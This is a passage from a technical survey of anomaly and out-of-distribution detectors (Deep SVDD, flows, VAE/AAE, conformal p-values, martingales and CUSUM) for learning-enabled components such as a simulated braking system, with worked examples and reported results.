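Fitting such a flow by maximum likelihood therefore minimises the Deep SVDD distance plus a term that penalises shrinking. With two outputs, halving both reduces the distance term to a quarter but adds $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ to the penalty. This lowers the loss when the average squared distance is 4, because the distance term falls by 3, but raises it when the average is 1, because the distance term falls by only 0.75. Complete collapse would make the loss infinite, so the network needs no restrictions on biases or on the centre.

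Since $\det J$ is constant, the distance from the centre also ranks inputs exactly by the flow's density. This is an advantage only if density is a good anomaly score, and the VAE experiments with house numbers showed that foreign images can have a higher likelihood than normal ones. Abu Zaid and colleagues note that flows trained on pixels mostly learn simple, low-level regularities. Their main tests apply the flows to features from a pretrained network.

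In those tests, uniformly scaling flows replaced the usual ones in three industrial inspection detectors. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products with and without defects, the average AUROC of the CFlow detector rose from 0.725 to 0.908. Much of this gain came from more reliable training, as the standard deviation over three runs fell from 0.128 to 0.011. U-Flow rose from 0.927 to 0.945, and FastFlow stayed about the same, at 0.913 and 0.910. Scores fell on some product types, such as candles in a second dataset, where FastFlow dropped from 0.965 to 0.849. All these comparisons are with other flows, so they do not show how much better a uniformly scaling flow would be than Deep SVDD on the same images.

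An invertible network must also have as many outputs as inputs. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels therefore needs 12,288 outputs, whereas Deep SVDD used 128 for CIFAR photographs. Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by increasing the determinant without limit, and Abu Zaid and colleagues add a penalty to control this. They also tried compressing images with a VAE and fitting the flow to its codes. This version was more stable with a uniformly scaling flow than with an ordinary one, but it did not match the specialised inspection detectors.

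## Turning scores into alarms

The three models score inputs on different scales. A reconstruction error of 40 may be ordinary for one camera and extreme for another, and a squared distance from a Deep SVDD centre has no natural unit. Inductive conformal anomaly detection, which Laxhammar and Falkman introduced in 2015, puts any of these scores on a common scale by ranking it among the scores of normal examples that the network did not train on. Engineers can use the resulting p-value to limit false alarms.

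### From a score to a p-value

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers split the normal data into a proper training set and a calibration set, and train the network on the first set only.
2. They score all $n$ calibration examples and store the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
3. During operation, the detector computes the score $s$ of each new input and its p-value, where the bars mean "the number of":

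$$p = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge s\}| + 1}{n + 1}.$$

4. The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01.

Suppose the calibration scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12. A new input with score 8.5 has two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is $3/10 = 0.3$. An input with score 15 gets $1/10 = 0.1$, the lowest value that nine calibration examples allow.

The calibration examples must not be used for training. A network usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold calibrated on training images would be too low.

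If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks in the joint ranking. The p-value is then equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1, so it falls below $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for any score, as long as the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

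The method doesn't guarantee how many anomalies the detector catches. A detector that scores inputs at random satisfies the false-alarm bound but flags anomalies no more often than normal inputs. A collapsed Deep SVDD network also satisfies it, because every input gets a p-value of 1. Converting scores to p-values doesn't make a detector better at ranking inputs either. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.929 for distinguishing photographed house numbers from CIFAR photographs, with both the raw score and its p-value.

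The false-alarm bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A project has only one calibration set, so its own false-alarm rate can exceed the bound. With 127 calibration images and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the detector raises an alarm when an image scores higher than all 127. If none of the 127 comes from the top 2% of normal scores, the true false-alarm rate is above 2%. The chance of this is $0.98^{127} \approx 0.08$, or about one calibration set in 13. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that keep the bound for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but a detector that uses them misses more anomalies.

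### Why the formula adds one

Cai and Koutsoukos divide the count by $n$, without adding 1 to either. This makes little difference to most p-values, but an input that scores higher than every calibration example gets a p-value of 0 instead of $1/(n+1)$.

The false-alarm bound can then fail. With 127 calibration images, one normal image in 128 gets a p-value of 0 and raises an alarm at any threshold, which is about eight times the permitted rate at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.0078, so the detector would never raise an alarm at this threshold. It would be useless, but it would stay within the bound, and its lack of alarms would show that the calibration set is too small.

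A p-value of zero is even worse for the test that combines p-values. The test raises each p-value to a negative power, so a single zero makes the result infinite. With the 2,040 calibration images of the braking test, one normal image in 2,041 would get a p-value of zero, or about one every 102 seconds at 20 frames a second.

### Combining p-values by betting

At 20 frames a second, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows an average of one false alarm every five seconds. A lower threshold needs a larger calibration set, since no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours of driving, which is 720,000 frames, engineers would need at least 720,000 calibration images. Waiting for several small p-values before raising an alarm is more practical.

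A martingale measures how much evidence they provide. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the money by

$$\kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, one of 0.5 by 0.71 and one of 1 by 0.5. If p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average factor is $\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$, so the bet is fair. When the p-values are also independent, the gambler can't expect to gain at any step. Ville's inequality then states that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For example, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

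The best $\kappa$ depends on how small the p-values of an anomaly are, which nobody knows in advance. The mixture martingale averages over all values:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \kappa\, p_k^{\kappa-1}\, d\kappa = \int_0^1 \kappa^N e^{L(1-\kappa)}\, d\kappa, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k.$$

Ten p-values of 0.5 give $L = 6.93$ and $M = 0.196$, so $\ln M \approx -1.6$. Ten p-values of 0.01 give $L = 46.05$ and $M \approx 1.8 \times 10^8$, so $\ln M \approx 19.0$.

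### The cumulative-sum detector

For the VAE, Cai and Koutsoukos compute a new $M$ for each frame and add up the evidence over time with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector:

$$S_t = \max\{0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln M_t - \delta\}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and then starts again from zero. (Their printed formula uses $M$ from the previous frame, without the logarithm. The experiments use the logarithm because $M$ can become very large.)

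One of the settings for the braking test is $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$. A frame with ten p-values of 0.5 changes the sum by $-1.6 - 6 = -7.6$, so the sum stays at zero on normal frames. A frame with ten p-values of 0.01 adds $19.03 - 6 = 13.03$. The sum is 143.3 after 11 such frames and 156.3 after 12, which raises the alarm. At 20 frames a second, this takes 0.6 seconds.

A brief disturbance does not cause an alarm. If only six frames are strange, the sum reaches about 78 and returns to zero within 11 normal frames.

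The deduction $\delta$ also determines which anomalies the detector can never catch. Ten p-values of 0.1 give $\ln M \approx 3.6$, which is less than 6. An anomaly that produces a p-value of 0.1 on every frame would therefore never raise an alarm, even though its scores always rank among the highest 10% of normal scores. The sum grows only when the ten p-values are below about 0.066.

The size of the calibration set limits how quickly an alarm can be raised. With 2,040 images and the +1 correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2041, and ten p-values of that size give $\ln M \approx 43.6$. Even the strangest input therefore takes five frames to raise an alarm.

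### Ten copies of one image

The VAE detector gets ten p-values from one frame by drawing ten codes from the encoder's distribution, decoding each and comparing the reconstructions with the frame. An AAE can do the same only if its encoder is stochastic, because a deterministic encoder would give ten identical reconstructions.

The ten copies are exchangeable, since their order does not matter, but this does not make their p-values independent, as Cai and Koutsoukos argue it does. All ten copies come from the same frame, and an unusual but normal frame tends to make all ten errors large. Measuring one tall person ten times doesn't give ten pieces of evidence that the population has grown taller. For example, in a normal run of the braking test, the VAE copied a speed-limit sign badly, and the evidence rose until the car had passed the sign.

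The table shows how much independence matters. It gives the chance that ten p-values from a normal input push $\ln M$ above a threshold, first if they are independent and then in the extreme case where all ten are equal.

| Threshold on $\ln M$ | Independent p-values | Identical p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 5% | 11% |
| 6 | at most 0.25% | 6.6% |
| 14 | at most 0.00008% | 2.0% |

The p-values of a real VAE fall somewhere between the two columns. To find out where, an engineer can compare the error's variation across copies of one normal image with its variation across different normal images. If the error varies much less across the copies, the right-hand column is the better guide.

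Averaging the ten factors $\kappa p_k^{\kappa-1}$ instead of multiplying them avoids the problem. Each factor has an expected value of 1 on normal inputs, so their average does too, however dependent they are. But the evidence is then far weaker. With $\kappa = 0.5$, ten p-values of 0.01 give 5 when averaged and almost ten million when multiplied.

### Ten successive frames

The Deep SVDD detector produces only one score per frame, so it computes $M$ from the p-values of the last ten frames and raises an alarm when $\ln M$ exceeds a threshold. Frames 50 milliseconds apart show almost the same scene, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the resulting p-values may be neither independent nor uniform. They argue that the frames in a short window are approximately exchangeable if the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes, because the frames then differ mainly by random noise.

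This defence has the same flaw as the one for the VAE. If the frames differ only by noise, they are exchangeable with one another but not with calibration images from other scenes. The faster the camera, the closer the ten p-values are to being identical. With a threshold of 14, at most 0.06 frames per hour would exceed the threshold on average if the p-values were independent, but about 1,400 per hour would exceed it, in runs of successive frames, if they were identical.

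Correlation between frames also weakens the calibration set. One run of the braking test lasts about 140 frames, so if the 2,040 calibration images included every frame of each run, they would come from only about 15 runs and contain far fewer than 2,040 independent scenes.

The bound on a single p-value still holds for both detectors if the calibration examples are independent draws from normal driving. Correlation between new frames does not change the average share of normal frames with p-values below $\varepsilon$, but it makes false alarms cluster. A strange but harmless sign visible for one second can cause 20 false alarms in a row. The bound on $M$ does not hold for either detector, and neither does any bound derived from it for the cumulative sum. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their alarm thresholds by searching over simulated episodes, so their low false-alarm rates were measured, not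 derived from the theory.

Engineers can recover a guarantee by treating a whole drive as one example. They run the complete detector on 99 normal drives, record the highest value of $S$ in each and use the largest of these as the threshold. If a new normal drive is exchangeable with those 99, the detector raises a false alarm on it with probability at most 1%, however strongly its frames are correlated. The drawback is that each drive counts as only one calibration example.

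### One p-value from many scores: iDECODe

A detector can also combine several scores for one input into a single p-value. iDECODe uses a network trained to predict which transformation has been applied to an image, such as a rotation, a change of size or a shift of its corners. Its predictions tend to be worse for unfamiliar images. The detector applies several random transformations to the new image, sums the prediction errors and ranks the total among those for the calibration images, each of which has its own random transformations.

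The scores for one image can depend on each other in any way, because the detector adds them before it computes the p-value. Each image contributes one sum, and the sums of normal images are exchangeable. Kaur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

Using five transformations instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.957 for house numbers and from 0.726 to 0.780 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the normal ones more closely. In tests with 1,000 calibration images, the average false-alarm rate stayed within the bound. But the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested was 0.05, which would mean an average of one false alarm per second on a camera running at 20 frames per second.

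The same approach would repair the VAE detector by giving it one valid p-value per frame. The detector could add up a frame's ten reconstruction errors and rank the total among totals from ten copies of each calibration image. This would not account for the correlation between frames, because iDECODe evaluates single inputs.

### Windows and separate drives: CODiT

A detector that scores frames one at a time can also miss anomalies in their order. If a camera freezes, every frame still looks normal, and so may each frame of a skid. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) instead scores a window of 16 frames as a whole. Its network learns to recognise whether the window has been played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in its second half or left unchanged. The error in this prediction is the anomaly score.

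Calibration windows from the same drive would overlap or resemble each other, so CODiT takes only one random window from each recorded drive. If the drives are independent, so are the windows. The detector repeats the procedure with several random transformations, each with its own set of calibration windows, and combines the resulting p-values by Fisher's method. For $N$ p-values with product $t$, the combined p-value is

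$$t \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

Five p-values of 0.1 give 0.011, which is much stronger evidence than any one of them.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that this keeps the false-alarm probability at or below $\varepsilon$. But Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and they derive that independence from the random choice of transformations and calibration windows. All the p-values come from the same test window, so an unusual normal window can make them all small, as one frame does for the VAE. If five p-values were identical, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value below 0.05 for 16% of normal windows. Adding the scores before computing a p-value, as iDECODe does, would avoid this problem.

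Each individual p-value in CODiT is still better justified than one from a calibration set full of neighbouring frames, but the calibration set is small as a result. One test had only 14 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be below $1/15 \approx 0.067$. Kaur and colleagues therefore also tried all overlapping windows from 34 drives, about 862 in total. The average false-alarm rate then matched $\varepsilon$ more closely, but the calibration windows were no longer independent.

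They also concede that the guarantee covers a sequence of windows only if each window has a fresh calibration set. Drawing new sets during operation would be too slow, so they reuse the same ones. A particular car's false-alarm rate can therefore exceed $\varepsilon$ if its calibration sets happen to be unrepresentative. Speed is already a constraint because each score takes about 3 milliseconds. Computing 20 scores one after another takes 60 milliseconds, but a camera running at 20 frames per second delivers an image every 50 milliseconds.

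### Reusing the calibration set

Reusing a calibration set makes p-values dependent even when the inputs are independent. Suppose the first new image scores higher than all nine calibration images. This suggests that the nine scores happen to be low, so the chance that the second new image also scores higher than all nine rises from 10% to $2/11$, or about 18%.

Bates and colleagues show that two p-values computed from the same $n$ calibration examples have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, which is tiny when the calibration set is large. But the effect adds up over many p-values. When there are three times as many p-values as calibration examples, Fisher's method with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5%. With 2,040 calibration images and one p-value per frame, a camera reaches that ratio in about five minutes.

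A higher threshold corrects this. Fisher's method compares $-2\sum \ln p_k$ with a threshold $c$ from the chi-square distribution. For $m$ p-values, the corrected threshold, as *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives it, is

$$c\sqrt{1+\tfrac{m}{n}} - 2m\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{m}{n}} - 1\right).$$

$c$ is 31.41 for ten p-values at the 5% level. The correction raises it to 31.44 with 2,040 calibration images and to 33.97 with 20. Within a window of ten frames, sharing the calibration set is therefore a minor problem compared with the similarity of the frames.

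A martingale that runs without restarting needs a different solution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact chance of each rank given all earlier ranks. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ inputs had rank $j$, the next one has it with probability

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

Their martingale bets against these probabilities instead of uniform ones, so Ville's inequality holds again. Unlike the mixture martingale, it can also bet on unusually low scores, such as those of smooth foreign images to which a VAE assigns a higher likelihood than to its training data.

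The corrected probabilities gradually adapt to the anomaly. If the inputs are anomalous from the start, the expected signal per frame shrinks in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$. With 2,040 calibration images, this signal halves after about 100 seconds. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed calibration set limits the power of every method that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores.

Shaer and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty from every bet to allow for errors in the calibration set. With 2,040 calibration images and 95% confidence, a standard penalty lets the money grow only while the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.03. During a long normal period, the bets lose money, which must be won back after a shift. With a constant bet, the detection delay therefore grows in proportion to the length of the normal period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster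 and Orabona, 2026) improves this method by dividing the money among bettors who start at different times, so that the delay grows only logarithmically. In the paper's experiments, the new detector caught shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples.

Their guarantee limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whereas the classical one for cumulative sums concerns the average time until a false alarm, which is certain to happen eventually. Any method that limits that probability has a detection delay that grows with the logarithm of the length of the normal period.

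Another option is to add each new input to the comparison set, which makes the p-values of exchangeable inputs independent if ties are broken at random. But anomalies also enter the set and start to look normal. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that after $T$ normal inputs and $\ell$ anomalous ones, the p-value is off by at most $\ell/(T+\ell)$, plus the error from having only $T$ normal examples. With $T = 2{,}040$, the first term is 0.01 after one second of anomalous frames and almost 0.5 after 100 seconds. A growing set can therefore work for anomalies that raise an alarm within seconds.

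All of these corrections assume that normal inputs are exchangeable, and most assume that they are independent. None accounts for the similarity of neighbouring video frames.

### Correlated and drifting data

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes two ways a time series can break exchangeability. The values can depend on each other, or their distribution can change over time.

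Dependence between scores often has only a limited effect on the validity of a single p-value. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) bounds this effect with a "switch coefficient", which measures how far the scores are from exchangeable. The bound covers processes in which the distant past has little influence on the present. Frames from different parts of a long drive may come close to meeting this condition, but neighbouring frames do not. The result supports using single p-values on video, but not multiplying bets on neighbouring frames.

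Gradual change is harder, because the calibration set goes out of date. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give each past score a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The false-alarm probability is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{W+1}\, d_i, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i,$$

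where $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new score and the $i$-th one trade places. For exchangeable data, every $d_i$ is zero and the usual bound returns.

Suppose there are 99 past scores with weight 1, each $d_i$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The bound is about 0.06. Keeping only 19 scores, each with $d_i = 0.01$, lowers it to about 0.02. But the smallest possible p-value is now $1/20 = 0.05$, so the detector cannot raise an alarm at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Martinez Gil and colleagues choose the weights automatically by making recent p-values as uniform as possible while keeping $W$ large enough for the smallest $\varepsilon$ the user needs.

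Adapting in this way is risky for a safety monitor. If fog thickens slowly enough, the detector may treat each new level as normal while the distance network's error keeps growing. *WATCH* (2025) aims to use weighted martingales to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm for severe ones. A mild shift in the inputs can still cause a large error in the component's output, so engineers have to measure that error before they let a detector adapt.

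## Checking the input together with the component's prediction

A label-aware detector compares an input with the training inputs that share its predicted class or value, rather than the whole training set. If the component classifies an image as a 7, the detector checks whether the image resembles the training images of 7s. Koutsoukos's team built label-aware versions of both autoencoders. It used the VAE version to detect adversarial images in 2020, published the AAE version in 2021, and ran the widest set of tests with a revised VAE in 2022.

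### How an unknown class can look ordinary

Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A network can complete its training task using $x_1$ alone, but the class depends only on $x_2$. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that if the network compresses its input as far as the task allows, a detector built on its code must fail. The code then contains no information about $x_2$. Selecting inputs by class does not change the distribution of $x_1$, so known and unknown classes produce the same distribution of codes, and any score computed from the code has an AUROC of 0.5.

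In one example, a network learned from unlabeled photographs of faces and then had to detect unfamiliar facial expressions. Heat maps showed that its encoding of a face depended little on the eyebrows and mouth, and the detector failed.

The proof applies only partly to autoencoders, because reconstruction error is measured against the whole input and so can reflect features missing from the code. But if the code omits facial expression, the decoder produces an average mouth on every face, and the error for a familiar grin can be as high as for an unfamiliar frown.

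A plain VAE has a further weakness, because its prior is a single distribution that covers all classes. Suppose the code is one number, the codes of two known classes lie around −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the codes of an unknown class lie near 0. A single normal distribution fitted to the known classes' codes peaks at 0, so the unknown class is scored as the most normal. The squared distance from the nearest class centre separates the classes easily, since it is about 4 for the unknown class and averages 0.25 for the known ones.

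The component's prediction $y'$ adds no new information about the input, but it allows a stricter check. The joint density of input and prediction is

$$p(x, y') = p(x)\,P(y' \mid x),$$

so a pair can be unusual because the input is rare or because the training labels contradict the prediction. An exact model of $p(x)$ would already give a low density to an unknown class that looks different from all known ones. The prediction helps with such classes because real models are inexact and fill the gaps between classes.

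*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a network trained only to separate known classes may learn features that do not distinguish known inputs from unknown ones. For example, a classifier of aeroplanes and ground vehicles does not need features that identify people. A label-aware autoencoder has to both reconstruct the input and account for its class, so it may keep features that either task alone would discard.

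### An adversarial autoencoder that predicts the class

In the 2021 detector, the encoder has two outputs, a class and a code. Cai and colleagues train it in three phases:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to reduce the reconstruction error. The decoder receives the code and a one-hot vector, which contains a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class.
2. The discriminator and encoder compete as in an ordinary AAE, with a standard normal prior.
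3. The encoder learns to classify labelled examples. Its loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to the correct class.

The encoder's class output is also the system's prediction, so the component and the detector are partly the same network. An engineer who wants to add this detector to an existing system therefore has to replace the system's classifier.

If the encoder classifies an unfamiliar digit as a 7, the decoder has to build the copy from the class 7 and a code for style, such as slant and thickness. The copy should then look more like a 7 than the input does. However, the three phases do not force the code to describe only style. Suppose that 0s have negative codes, 1s have positive codes, and together the codes follow the prior exactly. The discriminator cannot distinguish these codes from samples of the prior, although their sign reveals the class. The decoder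 can then use the code without the class vector and copy an unknown digit well.

The detector makes ten copies of each input. One version combines ten p-values in a martingale, the measure of accumulated evidence from the previous section. The other averages the copies' errors and computes a p-value by comparing the average with calibration scores from single copies. An average varies less than a single error, so the bound on false alarms does not strictly apply to this version unless the calibration scores are averages too.

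### A variational autoencoder with a prior for each prediction

The VAE-based detector adapts a model for estimating people's age from brain scans. Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Variational AutoEncoder For Regression*, replaced the VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on the value $c$ to be predicted:

$$p(z \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(uc,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert u \rVert = 1.$$

The mean of the prior moves along a line in the code space as age increases, and the model learns the direction $u$ of that line. The other directions can encode differences unrelated to age. On scans of 245 healthy people aged 18 to 86, the root-mean-square error in predicted age was 6.9 years, against 7.0 for an ordinary network. With measurements of brain regions instead of images, it was 9.0 years against 10.3. Reconstructing the input therefore did not make the predictions worse, but Zhao and colleagues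 did not test the model as an anomaly detector.

In the 2022 version, Cai and colleagues extend the model to classes and train it in two phases. They first train a predictor on the labels and fix its weights. They then train three other networks together: an encoder, a decoder, and a latent generator that turns the predicted class or value into the mean of the prior. These three maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid c)\big)\big].$$

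This is the usual VAE bound with a different prior. If the encoder and the prior both have standard deviation 1 in some dimension and their means are 1 and 3, that dimension contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-3)^2 = 2$ nats to the penalty. Training therefore gathers the codes of each predicted class around that class's mean. For digits, the latent generator is a single layer without an activation function, so it stores one mean per class. For distances, it is a small two-layer network.

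Since training the detector does not change the predictor, the predictor could be a component that is already in use. But the prediction affects the anomaly score less than it does in the AAE. The VAE's encoder receives only the input, and its decoder receives only the code. The prediction shapes the code space during training but is not used to compute the reconstruction error of a new input.

### Distance to the class centre

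A second score for the VAE uses the prediction directly. After training, the detector stores the mean code $m_k$ of the training examples of each class $k$. It scores an input with code $z$ and predicted class $y'$ by

$$\lVert z - m_{y'} \rVert^2.$$

(The published formula has the input $x$ in place of its code $z$.) This score resembles the Deep SVDD score, but it uses a separate centre for each class and a decoder that prevents collapse during training.

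Cai and colleagues rule this score out for regression because continuous values do not form classes with centres. However, the latent generator gives a mean for every predicted distance, so the squared distance between the code and that mean would be an obvious equivalent.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects more generally to scores of this type, because the best way to measure distance depends on the anomalies, which engineers do not have when they design the detector. Squared distance weights every code dimension equally, including dimensions irrelevant to the anomaly.

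### Weighting errors by their effect on the prediction

Because a VAE copies fine detail badly, a road sign or a lot of foliage can cause an alarm even if those pixels hardly affect the component's prediction. A saliency map gives each pixel a weight according to its influence on the prediction. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, use the map $s$ to weight the reconstruction error:

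$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} s_j\,(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Suppose a pixel on a road sign has an error of 0.6 and a weight of 0.1, and a pixel on the car ahead has an error of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9. Without weights the sign accounts for 90% of the total squared error. With weights the two pixels contribute equally.

The two label-aware detectors multiply the error by the weight before squaring it, so influential pixels count even more. In the same example, the car would then account for 90% of the score.

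The VAE and the AAE also compute the weights differently. The VAE uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predictor's output among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. It then scales the weights to have the same total for every image. The AAE uses the derivative of the predicted class's softmax score with respect to each pixel, and its formula doesn't include this scaling. The derivative becomes very small when the network is confident. With two classes it contains the factor $S(1-S)$, where $S$ is the softmax score, so raising $S$ from 0.5 to 0.999 divides the squared weights by about 60,000. An unfamiliar input that the AAE classifies confidently can therefore get a low anomaly score even if its copy is poor.

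Deep SVDD has no reconstruction error to weight, so Cai and Koutsoukos multiply the image by its saliency map and train a separate Deep SVDD network on these masked images.

All these versions depend on the component whose prediction is in doubt. If a distance network ignores a pedestrian, the saliency map gives the pedestrian little weight, and so does the detector. Saliency weighting can suppress alarms about irrelevant details, but it can also make the detector miss an object that the component missed.

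In simulated braking with gradually increasing rain, the weighting delayed alarms without clearly reducing errors. When Cai and Koutsoukos tuned each VAE detector separately to give no false alarms, the weighted one took about 24 frames to respond and the unweighted one about 19. Each missed at most two of 92 rainy episodes. The difference of about five frames is roughly a quarter of a second, in which a car at 97 km/h travels almost 7 metres. The weighting delayed Deep SVDD by only about one frame.

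Cai and Koutsoukos regard the delay as reasonable because rain just above the training limit barely affects the distance estimate. That is a fair point if the alarm is meant to warn of prediction errors, but the delay is a disadvantage if the alarm should give the car time to respond before those errors grow. Computing the map adds only about 4.4 milliseconds with the slower of the two algorithms they tried and 1.4 with the faster.

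### New backgrounds and unknown digits

The table shows AUROCs from the two papers on label-aware detectors. The AAE figures use the average error of ten copies, and the VAE figures combine ten copies in a martingale.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AAE | Label-aware VAE, reconstruction error | Label-aware VAE, class distance | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
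| Photographed house numbers | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Four unknown handwritten digits | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.723 |
| Four unknown digits in house numbers | 0.840 | – | – | – |
| Four unknown CIFAR-10 classes | 0.692 | – | – | – |
| Gearbox under high load | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.698 | – |

The first two rows are covariate shifts. Both models had learned only black-and-white handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The plain VAE did just as well, so the test gives no evidence for using the prediction. The test is also very easy, because a rule that flags any image containing colour would detect most of these inputs.

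The unknown digits introduce a label shift and make a much better test. Cai and colleagues trained on six randomly chosen digits and treated the other four as unknown. Both groups come from the same dataset, so the detector cannot rely on differences in background or camera. Yang, Yu and Desell call this design adjacent out-of-distribution detection and recommend it because tests that take the unknown classes from another dataset can hide the failure their paper describes.

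The strongest evidence for label-aware detection is the rise from 0.723 for the plain VAE to 0.878 for the label-aware one. Cai and colleagues attribute this rise to considering the output as well as the input. More precisely, the gain in this score must come from a code space organised by class, since the prediction does not affect a new input's reconstruction.

It is less clear whether the AAE's 0.943 makes it the better model, because the two papers used different networks and drew their six known digits separately. The choice of digits matters a great deal. In An and Cho's experiment with a plain VAE, for example, the AUROC was far below chance when the unknown digit was a 1.

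The AAE's result fell to 0.840 on house numbers and 0.692 on CIFAR-10 photographs, although it still classified the known classes with 97.2% and 90.1% accuracy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other methods detect unknown classes better, but note that their network is shallow enough to run online. A deeper network might help, but reconstruction error also indicates class less reliably in photographs, where most pixels show background and texture.

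Making ten copies had limited benefit. It raised the label-aware VAE's reconstruction score from 0.852 to 0.878 on unknown digits but lowered its class-distance score from 0.874 to 0.870. In the AAE, the martingale did better than the average in some tests and worse in others. Saliency weighting never raised the AAE's AUROC by more than 0.01 and usually lowered it slightly.

Learning the VAE's noise level during training, as in the σ-VAE, left the reconstruction score at 0.879 but lowered the class-distance score from 0.870 to 0.805. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the σ-VAE separating the classes less well. This is probably because a small learned noise level gives reconstruction more weight relative to the KL term, which then pulls the codes less firmly towards their class means. The σ-VAE also lowered the class-distance score on network traffic from the IoTID20 dataset. Settings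 that favour sharp copies may therefore make class distance a worse anomaly score.

### A gearbox under load and attacks on a doorbell

The gearbox data are vibrations of the output shaft in six conditions, from undamaged to a broken tooth with a bent shaft. Both models learned to identify the condition under low load and then had to detect readings taken under high load, which is a label concept shift.

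None of the detectors did well, even though this change of load lowered the component's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. The AAE reached 0.68 to 0.69, depending on how it combined the ten copies. The VAE reached 0.58 with reconstruction error and 0.70 with class distance. A detector can evidently miss much of a change that makes the component unreliable. The better result for class distance suggests that high load moves readings away from their usual cluster but leaves them fairly easy to reconstruct.

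A gearbox usually stays under high load for more than one reading, so a detector can average the scores of several readings. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 means that high load raises the average score by about 0.74 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 25 independent readings would then give an AUROC above 0.99. Successive vibration readings from one machine are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

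The network intrusion task was much easier. Cai and colleagues trained the VAE on 115 measurements of a Wi-Fi doorbell's traffic, both normal and under attack by BASHLITE malware. Attacks by another malware family, Mirai, were the unknown class. With either score, the detector made no errors on 50 sequences of known traffic and 50 Mirai sequences.

The label-aware VAE again made no errors when trained on normal traffic alone. With only one class, it is an ordinary VAE, and an earlier autoencoder had already achieved the same result. The test therefore shows that these attacks are easy to detect, but not that labels help.

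### Missing distances in the braking test

For regression, Cai and colleagues used the simulated braking system and its distance network. They created a label shift by removing all images with distances between 15 and 45 metres from the training data and retraining the model. In the test episodes the distance varied from 0 to 50 metres, so most of the range was missing from the training data. They also tested heavier rain and a leading vehicle of twice the size.

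The table gives the number of wrongly classified episodes out of 50, with ten copies per image.

| Test | Error | Plain reconstruction error | Saliency-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing distances | Missed episodes | 11 | 2 |
| Heavier rain | Missed episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Heavier rain | False alarms on normal episodes | 0 | 3 |
| Double-size vehicle | Missed episodes | 0 | 0 |

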